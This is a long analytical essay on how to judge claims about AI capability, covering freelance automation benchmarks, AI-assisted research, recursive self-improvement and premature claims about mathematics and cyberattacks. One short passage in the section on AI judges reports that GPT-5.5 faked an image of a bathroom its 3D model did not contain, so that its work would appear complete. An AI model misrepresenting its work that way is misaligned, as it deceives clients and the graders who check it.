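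In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Its successes were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, so the projects it completed were worth less than average. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about as often.

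Some failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures to the weak skills in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part list, above all to agents' inability to look at or listen to their own work, notice faults and correct them. Agents succeeded in areas where models were already strong, such as writing, image generation and simple code. This is useful evidence that component skills can explain results on whole projects, though the researchers explained the failures after seeing them rather than predicting them. Hendrycks co-wrote both papers.

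The best score rose to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and then jumped in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for Fable 5. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), that figure was based on only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation. The 15.8% figure matches 38 successes out of all 240 projects.

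Part of the rise comes from a better harness. Agents now get up to 24 hours, compared with one hour in the first evaluations. They also get over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises the work like a demanding client until the first agent fixes it. The model mattered too, since Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 in a similar harness, although it also had a higher spending limit ($150 per project, compared with $50). At the full $150 per attempt, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The true cost was lower because $150 was a maximum, but someone would also have had to find the one good result in six.

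An AI judge can't yet grade this work reliably. The Center for AI Safety adjusted one until it matched human verdicts on earlier models' work, then tried it on newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't contain. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D file in the right software.

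### Why the two tests disagree

In autumn 2025, GPT-5 beat professionals on 39% of GDPval tasks but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham found a similar gap in February 2026, when the top scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

When GPT-5 lost a GDPval task to a human, experts most often judged its work acceptable but worse than the human's. They called only about 29% of these failures bad or catastrophic, so roughly 18% of all its GDPval work was unfit for use. Clients in the Remote Labor Index would have turned down more than 98% of the AI work. A softer standard in GDPval does not by itself explain that difference.

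Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success did not fall as human time rose. Length may therefore not explain why models do worse on these freelance projects than on GDPval tasks, even though the projects take about four times as long and models won less often on longer GDPval tasks. Models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. Time horizons like METR's therefore fitted the results poorly.

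The kind of work better explains the gap. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing that ends in a document. The Remote Labor Index includes more work on drawings, sound, video and 3D models, partly because the evaluators needed results they could see or hear in a web browser. A system that is strong in language and knowledge but weak in perception will do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index. The early harness widened the gap because it gave agents little time and few of the programs that designers use.

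APEX-Agents, a third benchmark, supports this reading. Its tasks come from banking, consulting and corporate law and take experts only about two hours, but the best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below GDPval's. The benchmark uses tasks chosen because they were hard for models, and it mixes irrelevant files with the relevant ones so that the agent has to work out which matter. The irrelevant files make the tasks more like office work, but the selection of hard tasks probably makes the score too low as an estimate of performance on ordinary work.

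GDPval covers 44 occupations and leaves out manual work, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need teamwork or conversations with the client, so none of these numbers is the share of jobs that AI can do. A manager can learn more from whichever test is more like the work in her own department. The hospital's literature review resembles a GDPval task only if the agent doesn't have to deal with problems such as a missing file or a doctor who changes the question.

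### What happened when developers used AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra changes weren't simply broken, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done, because people with a target for code changes can meet it by making each change smaller.

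Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work through to the finished product. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Simple arithmetic can produce a gap of this size. If coding takes a share s of the effort behind a release and becomes k times as fast while everything else stays the same, then

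speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

A rise of 180% means k is 2.8. If coding takes 36% of the effort, the speed-up is 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or about 1.3. Under the same assumption, even instant coding would raise releases by at most 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it, test it and agree to publish it. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, and other explanations are possible. Developers may have put more into each release, or started projects they never finished. The downloads also suggest a limit on demand, in that users don't want twice as much software just because developers can write it.

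### Whether organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between how well it does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

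The evidence from software and from history fits their view. Programming has unusually good automatic checks and eager users, yet most of the extra activity did not lead to extra releases. Other fields have fewer automatic checks and more rules about who may approve the work. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and aeroplanes took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change first.

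The best reply is that these delays come from having to fit tools into existing work, and an AI system that could do a whole job would need far less fitting in. A client on a freelance platform doesn't reorganise her company when she hires a different designer, and she wouldn't have to if the designer were an AI. New firms could also build themselves around such systems and take customers from slower rivals. Workers couldn't count on moving to new kinds of jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a system able to do all of today's remote work would probably have general enough skills to learn the new jobs too.

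This reply is persuasive for a system that could do nearly all of a job unsupervised. In July 2026 the best system succeeded on about one in six freelance projects, and a person still had to check which ones. At that rate the client still has to supervise, and her gains are limited by how fast she can check the work. But the automation rate had risen sixfold in nine months, and much of the organisational delay comes from review, which AI might also learn to do. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether AI systems learn to judge open-ended work reliably. If they do, software releases should begin to grow about as fast as coding activity, and the gap that Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured should close.

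## Whether AI can automate AI research, judged skill by skill

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build their successors, which are then better at building the next ones. Many safety warnings depend on it because, if the process ran with little human help, capabilities could grow faster than developers can test new systems or governments can write rules for them. The term covers both the claim that AI helps researchers build better AI, which is already true, and the very different claim that AI could design its own successor without human researchers.

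AI research takes at least four skills: writing code, choosing experiments, judging which proposals are worth pursuing, and running a project without help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar progression among the company's employees. New staff fix a button that someone else found was broken, more experienced staff work out for themselves why a network is slow, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on.

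### Writing code

Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code as of May 2026. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and later to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review this code.

These shares don't show how much work people still do, because someone may have planned the code, rejected two earlier versions and corrected the third. Faster coding also shifts the delay to other steps, as it did in the firms where software releases rose much less than coding activity. In AI research, much of the delay comes from experiments, which need expensive computing time, so a lab's choice of experiments matters a lot.

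### Choosing experiments

A good idea can fail because of bad code, so a test of whole projects can't show how well a model chooses experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from coding them by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words and interprets the results, but cannot run experiments itself. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between Researchers should come from their choices.

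Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks private but published a similar one as an example. The Researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small language model on. The score is how well that model predicts good text, averaged over the languages. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the Mandarin pages and how often to repeat the Zulu ones. Each run gets 40 hours on a single H100, an AI processor.

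For comparison, 24 human experts took the Researcher's role, with at least two on each task. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field first. They had the same Coder and the same budget, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The standard is the best expert attempt on each task:

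compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The table also gives each model's final result, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
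| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 |

Of these models, only Opus 5.5 has an interval wholly above 1. The intervals are wide because results often differed greatly from task to task. The comparison is strict in one respect, because it sets a model's average run against the best human attempt. A model run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

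The two columns give very different impressions of the same work. A multiplier of 2.3 is like matching the expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours, yet Opus 5.5 finished only 14% further above the weak solution than the expert did. Improvements get harder to find as a solution gets better, so a large saving in time can go with a small gain in quality. The trends also differ, and someone could quote either as the speed at which AI is learning to do research. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the final result has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

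Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the models' solutions for new ideas. They had another model classify 540 of the solutions that AI Researchers submitted, and none contained a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 72% combined known methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a known method. The lack of inventions may therefore be due to the limit of 40 hours on one processor rather than a limit of AI.

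People were still better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

### Judging proposals

A Researcher in TasteVal gets a score after each solution it submits, but someone deciding which project to start has no score to guide them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test how well models make that decision. For each pair, the model picks the proposal it thinks is better, and its score is how often it agrees with experienced researchers.

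Claude Fable 5 did best of the models, with 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Guessing on 92 pairs would give 50% on average and usually between 40% and 60%, so even the best model's score is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance, although in TasteVal it chose experiments about as well as the best experts. Baig and colleagues warn that 92 pairs are too few to say much about how the models compare.

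How much this matters depends on how reliable the labels are. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had simply misread a proposal. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences that a researcher felt strongly about. It reached 77% with filters that included keeping only proposals whose scores were at least two points apart.

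Baig and colleagues measured agreement against the two researchers who had not joined the same discussion, so colleagues persuading each other doesn't fully explain the rise. But the filters removed the close calls, so the 77% applies to fairly clear cases, and the models did badly even on those.

Errors in the labels explain only a little of the gap. Suppose that each pair has a right answer, and that the label and a second researcher each find it independently with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

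q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

This gives a q of about 0.87. A model that matches such labels 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time, still far below 87%.

The calculation assumes that agreeing with the experts is a sign of being right, which is harder to establish than the agreement itself. The labels record what researchers expected, not what happened when the proposals were tried. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that judgements of an idea often flip once someone has carried it out. A model that judged proposals better than the experts would lose marks on TASTE wherever it disagreed with them. The result is therefore good evidence that models don't share experts' taste in safety research, but weaker evidence that the models' taste is bad.

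*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to using outcomes. It had six models read the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what people in those areas published in 2026. The models often picked the tasks and methods that people went on to use, but rarely the concrete approach. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, thought the AI proposals least likely to succeed when no human paper shared the idea. This is evidence against the models having spotted opportunities that everyone else had missed, though it again relies on expert opinion.

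### Running a project without help

AI agents can already run a research project that produces useful results if the goal is measurable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models while largely preserving the models' other abilities. The agents proposed the training methods and the data. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, although each researcher had at most eight hours.

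Combining the skills did not seem to cause trouble in TasteVal. Claude Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.80 when it wrote and ran its own code, compared with 0.84 when it gave instructions to a separate Coder.

Opus 5.0 seemed to do worse without a measurable goal. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the data for checking solutions on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. Still, a researcher at a leading lab usually has to decide what counts as progress, so the lower figure may be closer to real conditions.

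Better judgement can improve an agent whose other skills stay the same. *The Tasteful Agent* describes a test that uses recorded outcomes to grade choices of direction partway through long tasks. The researchers trained a model to make these choices, and its advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%.

Together, these studies support the claim that AI can do much of the experimental work in AI research once a person has chosen a measurable problem, but not the broader claim that AI can do AI research. None of them tests whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, work with colleagues or manage a training run on thousands of processors. Weakness in any one of these skills could stop a fully automated lab. A lab with people in it is less constrained, because a few good researchers can choose problems for a large number of agents. Research could therefore speed up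 a great deal long before AI can do it alone.

### Whether the work is speeding up

Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that this meant AI helping researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and fix bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), AI agents already control part of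 the computing power for developing future Gemini models, so the skill that TasteVal measures is directly relevant.

Both statements can be true. Suppose each year's progress takes 30% more research work than the last, because the easy improvements are gone, and AI supplies exactly that extra work. AI is then a major factor, since progress would have slowed without it, but the rate of progress has not changed. The two statements were also made at different times. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and the October report came out with the first. A faster launch schedule is also weak evidence of faster progress, because the four models are not successive generations but offer different balances of speed and depth.

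The November statement describes AI's help as a major factor without quantifying it, so it is hard to compare with the October finding. To settle the question, Google would need to estimate how fast Gemini would have improved without that help.

There is stronger evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an outside assessment by METR, which estimated that capabilities there had been advancing about twice as fast (interval roughly 1.3 to 3) since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers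 therefore cannot fully check the estimate. If it is right, it supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research, but not yet the claim that AI can do the research alone.

### What the results imply for forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people at everything depend heavily on how fast it improves at research. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend, restated in terms of general capability, into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model. Its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and its estimated chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

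They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skills they did not test, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the one they measured. The scores on TASTE give some reason to doubt that. Progress may also slow if further gains require new ideas, since the models have so far relied on tuning and combining known methods. But AI companies may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments, and the trend could steepen if they start.

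Jaffe and Sherburn also applied the trend to an economic model of when progress in algorithms would sustain itself without more hardware. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress in the model sustains itself over most of the plausible range of assumptions. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself over only half the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The forecast is therefore sensitive to the last few skills that a lab still has to pay people for, even if AI is better at the rest.

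## When a claim of broad capability is premature

A claim is premature if it goes beyond the evidence available at the time, whether or not it later proves true. Jaffe and Sherburn's extrapolation from a trend in one research skill put superintelligence in late 2028. If it does arrive then, that will not show that the trend was enough evidence to expect it.

Suppose a hospital manager watches an AI system write one good drug review and announces that it can write them unsupervised. A year later, a newer version can do this. The manager still had no good reason for the announcement, and doctors who relied on it during that year would have put patients at risk.

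| | Later true | Later false |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supported the claim | Well-founded claim | Reasonable mistake |
| Evidence did not support the claim | Premature claim that came true | Premature claim that failed |

A claim can be false without being premature, because good evidence sometimes misleads. An exaggerated claim is premature because it overstates a real result, but a premature claim may have no result behind it at all. Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, so it is premature if the forecaster is more confident than the evidence allows. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance has not made a mistake just because it fails to happen.

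It also matters whether the claim is about one model or about AI in general. A better model released later can make "AI can prove new theorems" true, but it cannot make "GPT-5 can prove new theorems" true.

### Three older claims

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. His evidence included programs he had helped write that proved logic theorems and solved puzzles. Those programs searched through possible steps in problems that people had already stated precisely. Nobody had shown that a machine could see, hold an everyday conversation or use common sense, and in 1985 machines still could not do most human work.

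Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Image recognition was improving fast, which was good evidence about one part of the job. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, compare them with the patient's history and discuss the results with other doctors. Five years later, hospitals were still training and hiring them. Narayanan and Mitchell use this case in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* to describe a common mistake. A researcher picks a benchmark that covers a small part of a job, sees scores rise quickly and projects the trend onto the whole job. Mitchell adds that the builders of expert systems made a related mistake in the 1980s, when they interviewed doctors and turned the answers into rules. Much of what a doctor knows is hard to put into words, so the rules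 left it out.

The third case is harder to judge. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete version of AGI. They supported this with examples from mathematics, programming, law and medicine, and acknowledged that their approach was informal. The examples showed that GPT-4 could do many different things, but not how often it would succeed on new items. The paper also listed planning and long-term memory among the model's weaknesses. GPT-4 later scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, but DeepMind's scale already counted ChatGPT as AGI at its lowest level, "Emerging". The paper's careful wording was therefore defensible under DeepMind's definition, but the evidence fell well short of showing that GPT-4 was close to human ability in general, as a reader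 might have inferred from the title.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists over a thousand of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems on a website, each with a status such as "open" or "solved". In October 2025, researchers used GPT-5 to look for published solutions to the open ones. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claims about this work grew. After a modest first post, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then described this as solving ten "previously unsolved" problems that had "all been open for decades".

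Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of such a paper. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied: "This is embarrassing." Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

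Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney described the work a month later, in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They gave GPT-5 a link to or screenshot of each open problem and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress. It found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. They never saw it invent a correct reference.

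The retrieval was impressive. Erdős problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that has been cited about 700 times, and a person would have had to work out which of the citing papers mattered. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first try. For problem 515, it identified a paper whose result was more general than the question Erdős asked, so matching words would not have been enough.

Discovery, the ability to find a proof that nobody has published, went unmeasured. The prompt asked for a search, so the results were not evidence for or against that ability. Weil's claim about the ten problems was false, and the references GPT-5 had supplied were enough to show it. The broader idea that AI could solve open Erdős problems was premature. The only sign of it in the same project was problem 848, which Sawhney and Sellke settled by combining a new idea from GPT-5 with suggestions from three online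 commenters.

### The proofs of 2026

The broader claim came true about eleven weeks after Weil's post. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had proved Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls 728 the first Erdős problem that people recognised as solved by an AI system on its own. A forum member who had often found earlier proofs of supposedly new results searched the literature and found none for this problem.

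In May, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. As *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports, the company this time published supporting remarks from several mathematicians, including Bloom. In September, an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the flow of fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second solution ever to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. By October, AI had also proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026)

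On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Two organisations that support the checking software and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. There is still no version that people can read, and Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). The result shows that an expert working with AI can settle the best-known open problem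 in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do without the expert, or whether it can explain what it has found.

People still sometimes mistake an AI system's retrieval of a known result for a discovery. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 Erdős problems marked as open and human experts evaluated the results. They counted 13 problems as addressed, but the solutions to eight of those were already in the literature. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, had to drop one because somebody had already published the answer. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys papers that made substantial use of AI and finds 717 records of named open problems. The oldest problem it lists as fully resolved is the Ramanujan-Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, so the AI-assisted paper did not answer an open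 question.

A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tried to measure a success rate by choosing 68 open conjectures in advance for their interest and difficulty. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Proofs had to be in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, including one that Erdős posed in 1931. The other 63 conjectures remained open after more than $220,000 of computing.

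The 3% figure probably understates the mathematical ability of these models, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. The figure also dates from September, and newer models exist. Still, it shows that AI could not by then solve most of the open problems people gave it, despite the impression a string of famous results might give.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user told it to. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are two skills. The first is noticing a mistake in the code, and the second is building an attack that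 uses the mistake, for example to run the attacker's own program.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes from version 147 of the Firefox web browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4%, a figure that spread widely. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. A critic objected that Mythos Preview's rate fell to 4.4% when Anthropic removed two bugs, that Mozilla had already fixed both, and that the test left out important parts of the browser's defences.

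Anthropic's own system card confirms these conditions. The test had no process sandbox, the barrier that normally stops an attack on a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost every successful run used the same two bugs. The exact percentages are in charts, which the web page *Firefox 147* transcribes:

| | Full attack | Full or partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, all bugs | 72.4% | 84.0% |
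| Mythos Preview, without the two bugs | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6, all bugs | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Opus 4.6, without the two bugs | about 0% | 7.6% |

The critic was therefore right that 72.4%, the share of attempts that succeeded, is not the chance of turning any given Firefox bug into an attack. The 250 attempts began from 50 groups of crashes, but the model was free to look through all of them and choose, and it nearly always chose the same two easily exploited bugs.

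The 4.4% figure also leaves out the skill of choosing the easiest bug to exploit, which was part of the test and matters because a real attacker needs only one. Without the two bugs, Mythos Preview still made at least partial progress, such as a crash it could control, about as often as it did with them. It used four different bugs for full attacks, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test is good evidence of a large improvement over the earlier model, but it doesn't show much about attacks on a fully defended browser.

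Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills. On an index of about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure skill at exploiting flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

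The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws on public record at 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the increase could have come from people looking harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that the newer one's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. These advantages could matter a lot in practice because, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), AI bug reports had a reputation only months earlier as "unwanted slop" that took volunteers time to check.

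Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws was therefore well founded, but its claim of a leap in finding them went beyond what the public evidence could establish. Anthropic may have had better evidence, which complicates the definition, because a claim can be well founded for the speaker before anyone else has reason to accept it. Carlini and colleagues could not describe most of the flaws, because more than 99% were still unpatched and the details would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify, and published cryptographic fingerprints of the unreleased documents. Once the documents are public, anyone can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

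### Premature denials

A denial of capability can also go beyond the evidence. Two days after the news about Weil's post, Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". But GPT-5 had searched for answers because its users told it to. Weil and Olson drew opposite conclusions about a skill that nobody had tested. Mathematical results in 2026 overturned the suggestion that such models can only repeat existing answers, but they have not settled whether OpenAI will build a superintelligence.

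A denial can also be correct and still mislead. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had known that at least 41.6% of certain values, called zeros, obey the hypothesis, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported both the failure and the progress, so its claim matched its evidence. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* was right to correct anyone who had heard a stronger claim, but it added that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. The hypothesis was proved about three months later, in November. That proof could have taken another route, so the statement may be true of Claude's August result, but it was badly wrong as a guide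 to how long the problem would last, because one model's failed attempt is weak evidence of what the next model will do.

The belief that language models cannot plan had more evidence, because early models did fail the tests. But those results supported a claim only about those models, and people often stated it as a permanent limit of language models in general.

Companies sometimes deny a capability prematurely when they declare a model safe. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* gives several examples from 2025. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, and didn't explain what score would have changed this conclusion. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test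 of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts.

Reported limits can also become outdated quickly. Outside testers reported in April that an early version of Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Within weeks, a newer version became the first model to complete every attack simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Epoch AI notes, however, that it finished one of them in only three of ten attempts. The April testers had allowed for such a change by describing their results as a lower bound.

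### Evidence for each strength of claim

The mathematician Terence Tao argued in a 2026 lecture that most announcements of AI proofs fall short of controlled evidence. Companies rarely disclose their failures, their costs or how much humans helped, and it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models seldom attempt the same problems. Which of these gaps matters depends on how much someone wants to claim.

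| Claim | Evidence the speaker needs |
|---|---|
| The system did this once | A checked result, a search for earlier solutions and an account of what people contributed |
| It succeeds at a certain rate | Problems chosen in advance, a report of every failure and the budget per attempt |
| It is better than earlier systems | The same problems and budget for each, on a test that none of them has nearly completed |
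| It has the skill behind the result | New and varied problems, including some without the easiest route to success |
| It can take over a job | Complete pieces of work, judged by people who do the job, and the time they spend checking |
| It is generally capable | Such results across a broad sample of unfamiliar work, with its weakest skills reported separately |
| It will be able to do this by a certain date | A measured trend in the relevant skills, a reason to expect it to continue and a stated probability |
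| It cannot do this | Many attempts with a good harness and a generous budget |

The last row requires many attempts because success can depend on chance. In the additional runs on the Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts but two others in only one of three. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt will fail 67% of the time, and five independent attempts will all fail about 13% of the time. Even after many failures, a claim that the system lacks the ability applies only to the model, harness and budget tested.

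## Whether premature claims weaken experts' trust in safety warnings

If an AI researcher overstates what a model can do, colleagues may take that person's next warning less seriously, even when it is sound. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears that people who kept announcing that AGI was imminent may leave the world with "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive".

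The argument that this is happening among AI experts has four premises:

1. Experts take safety warnings to rest on claims about what AI systems can do or soon will.
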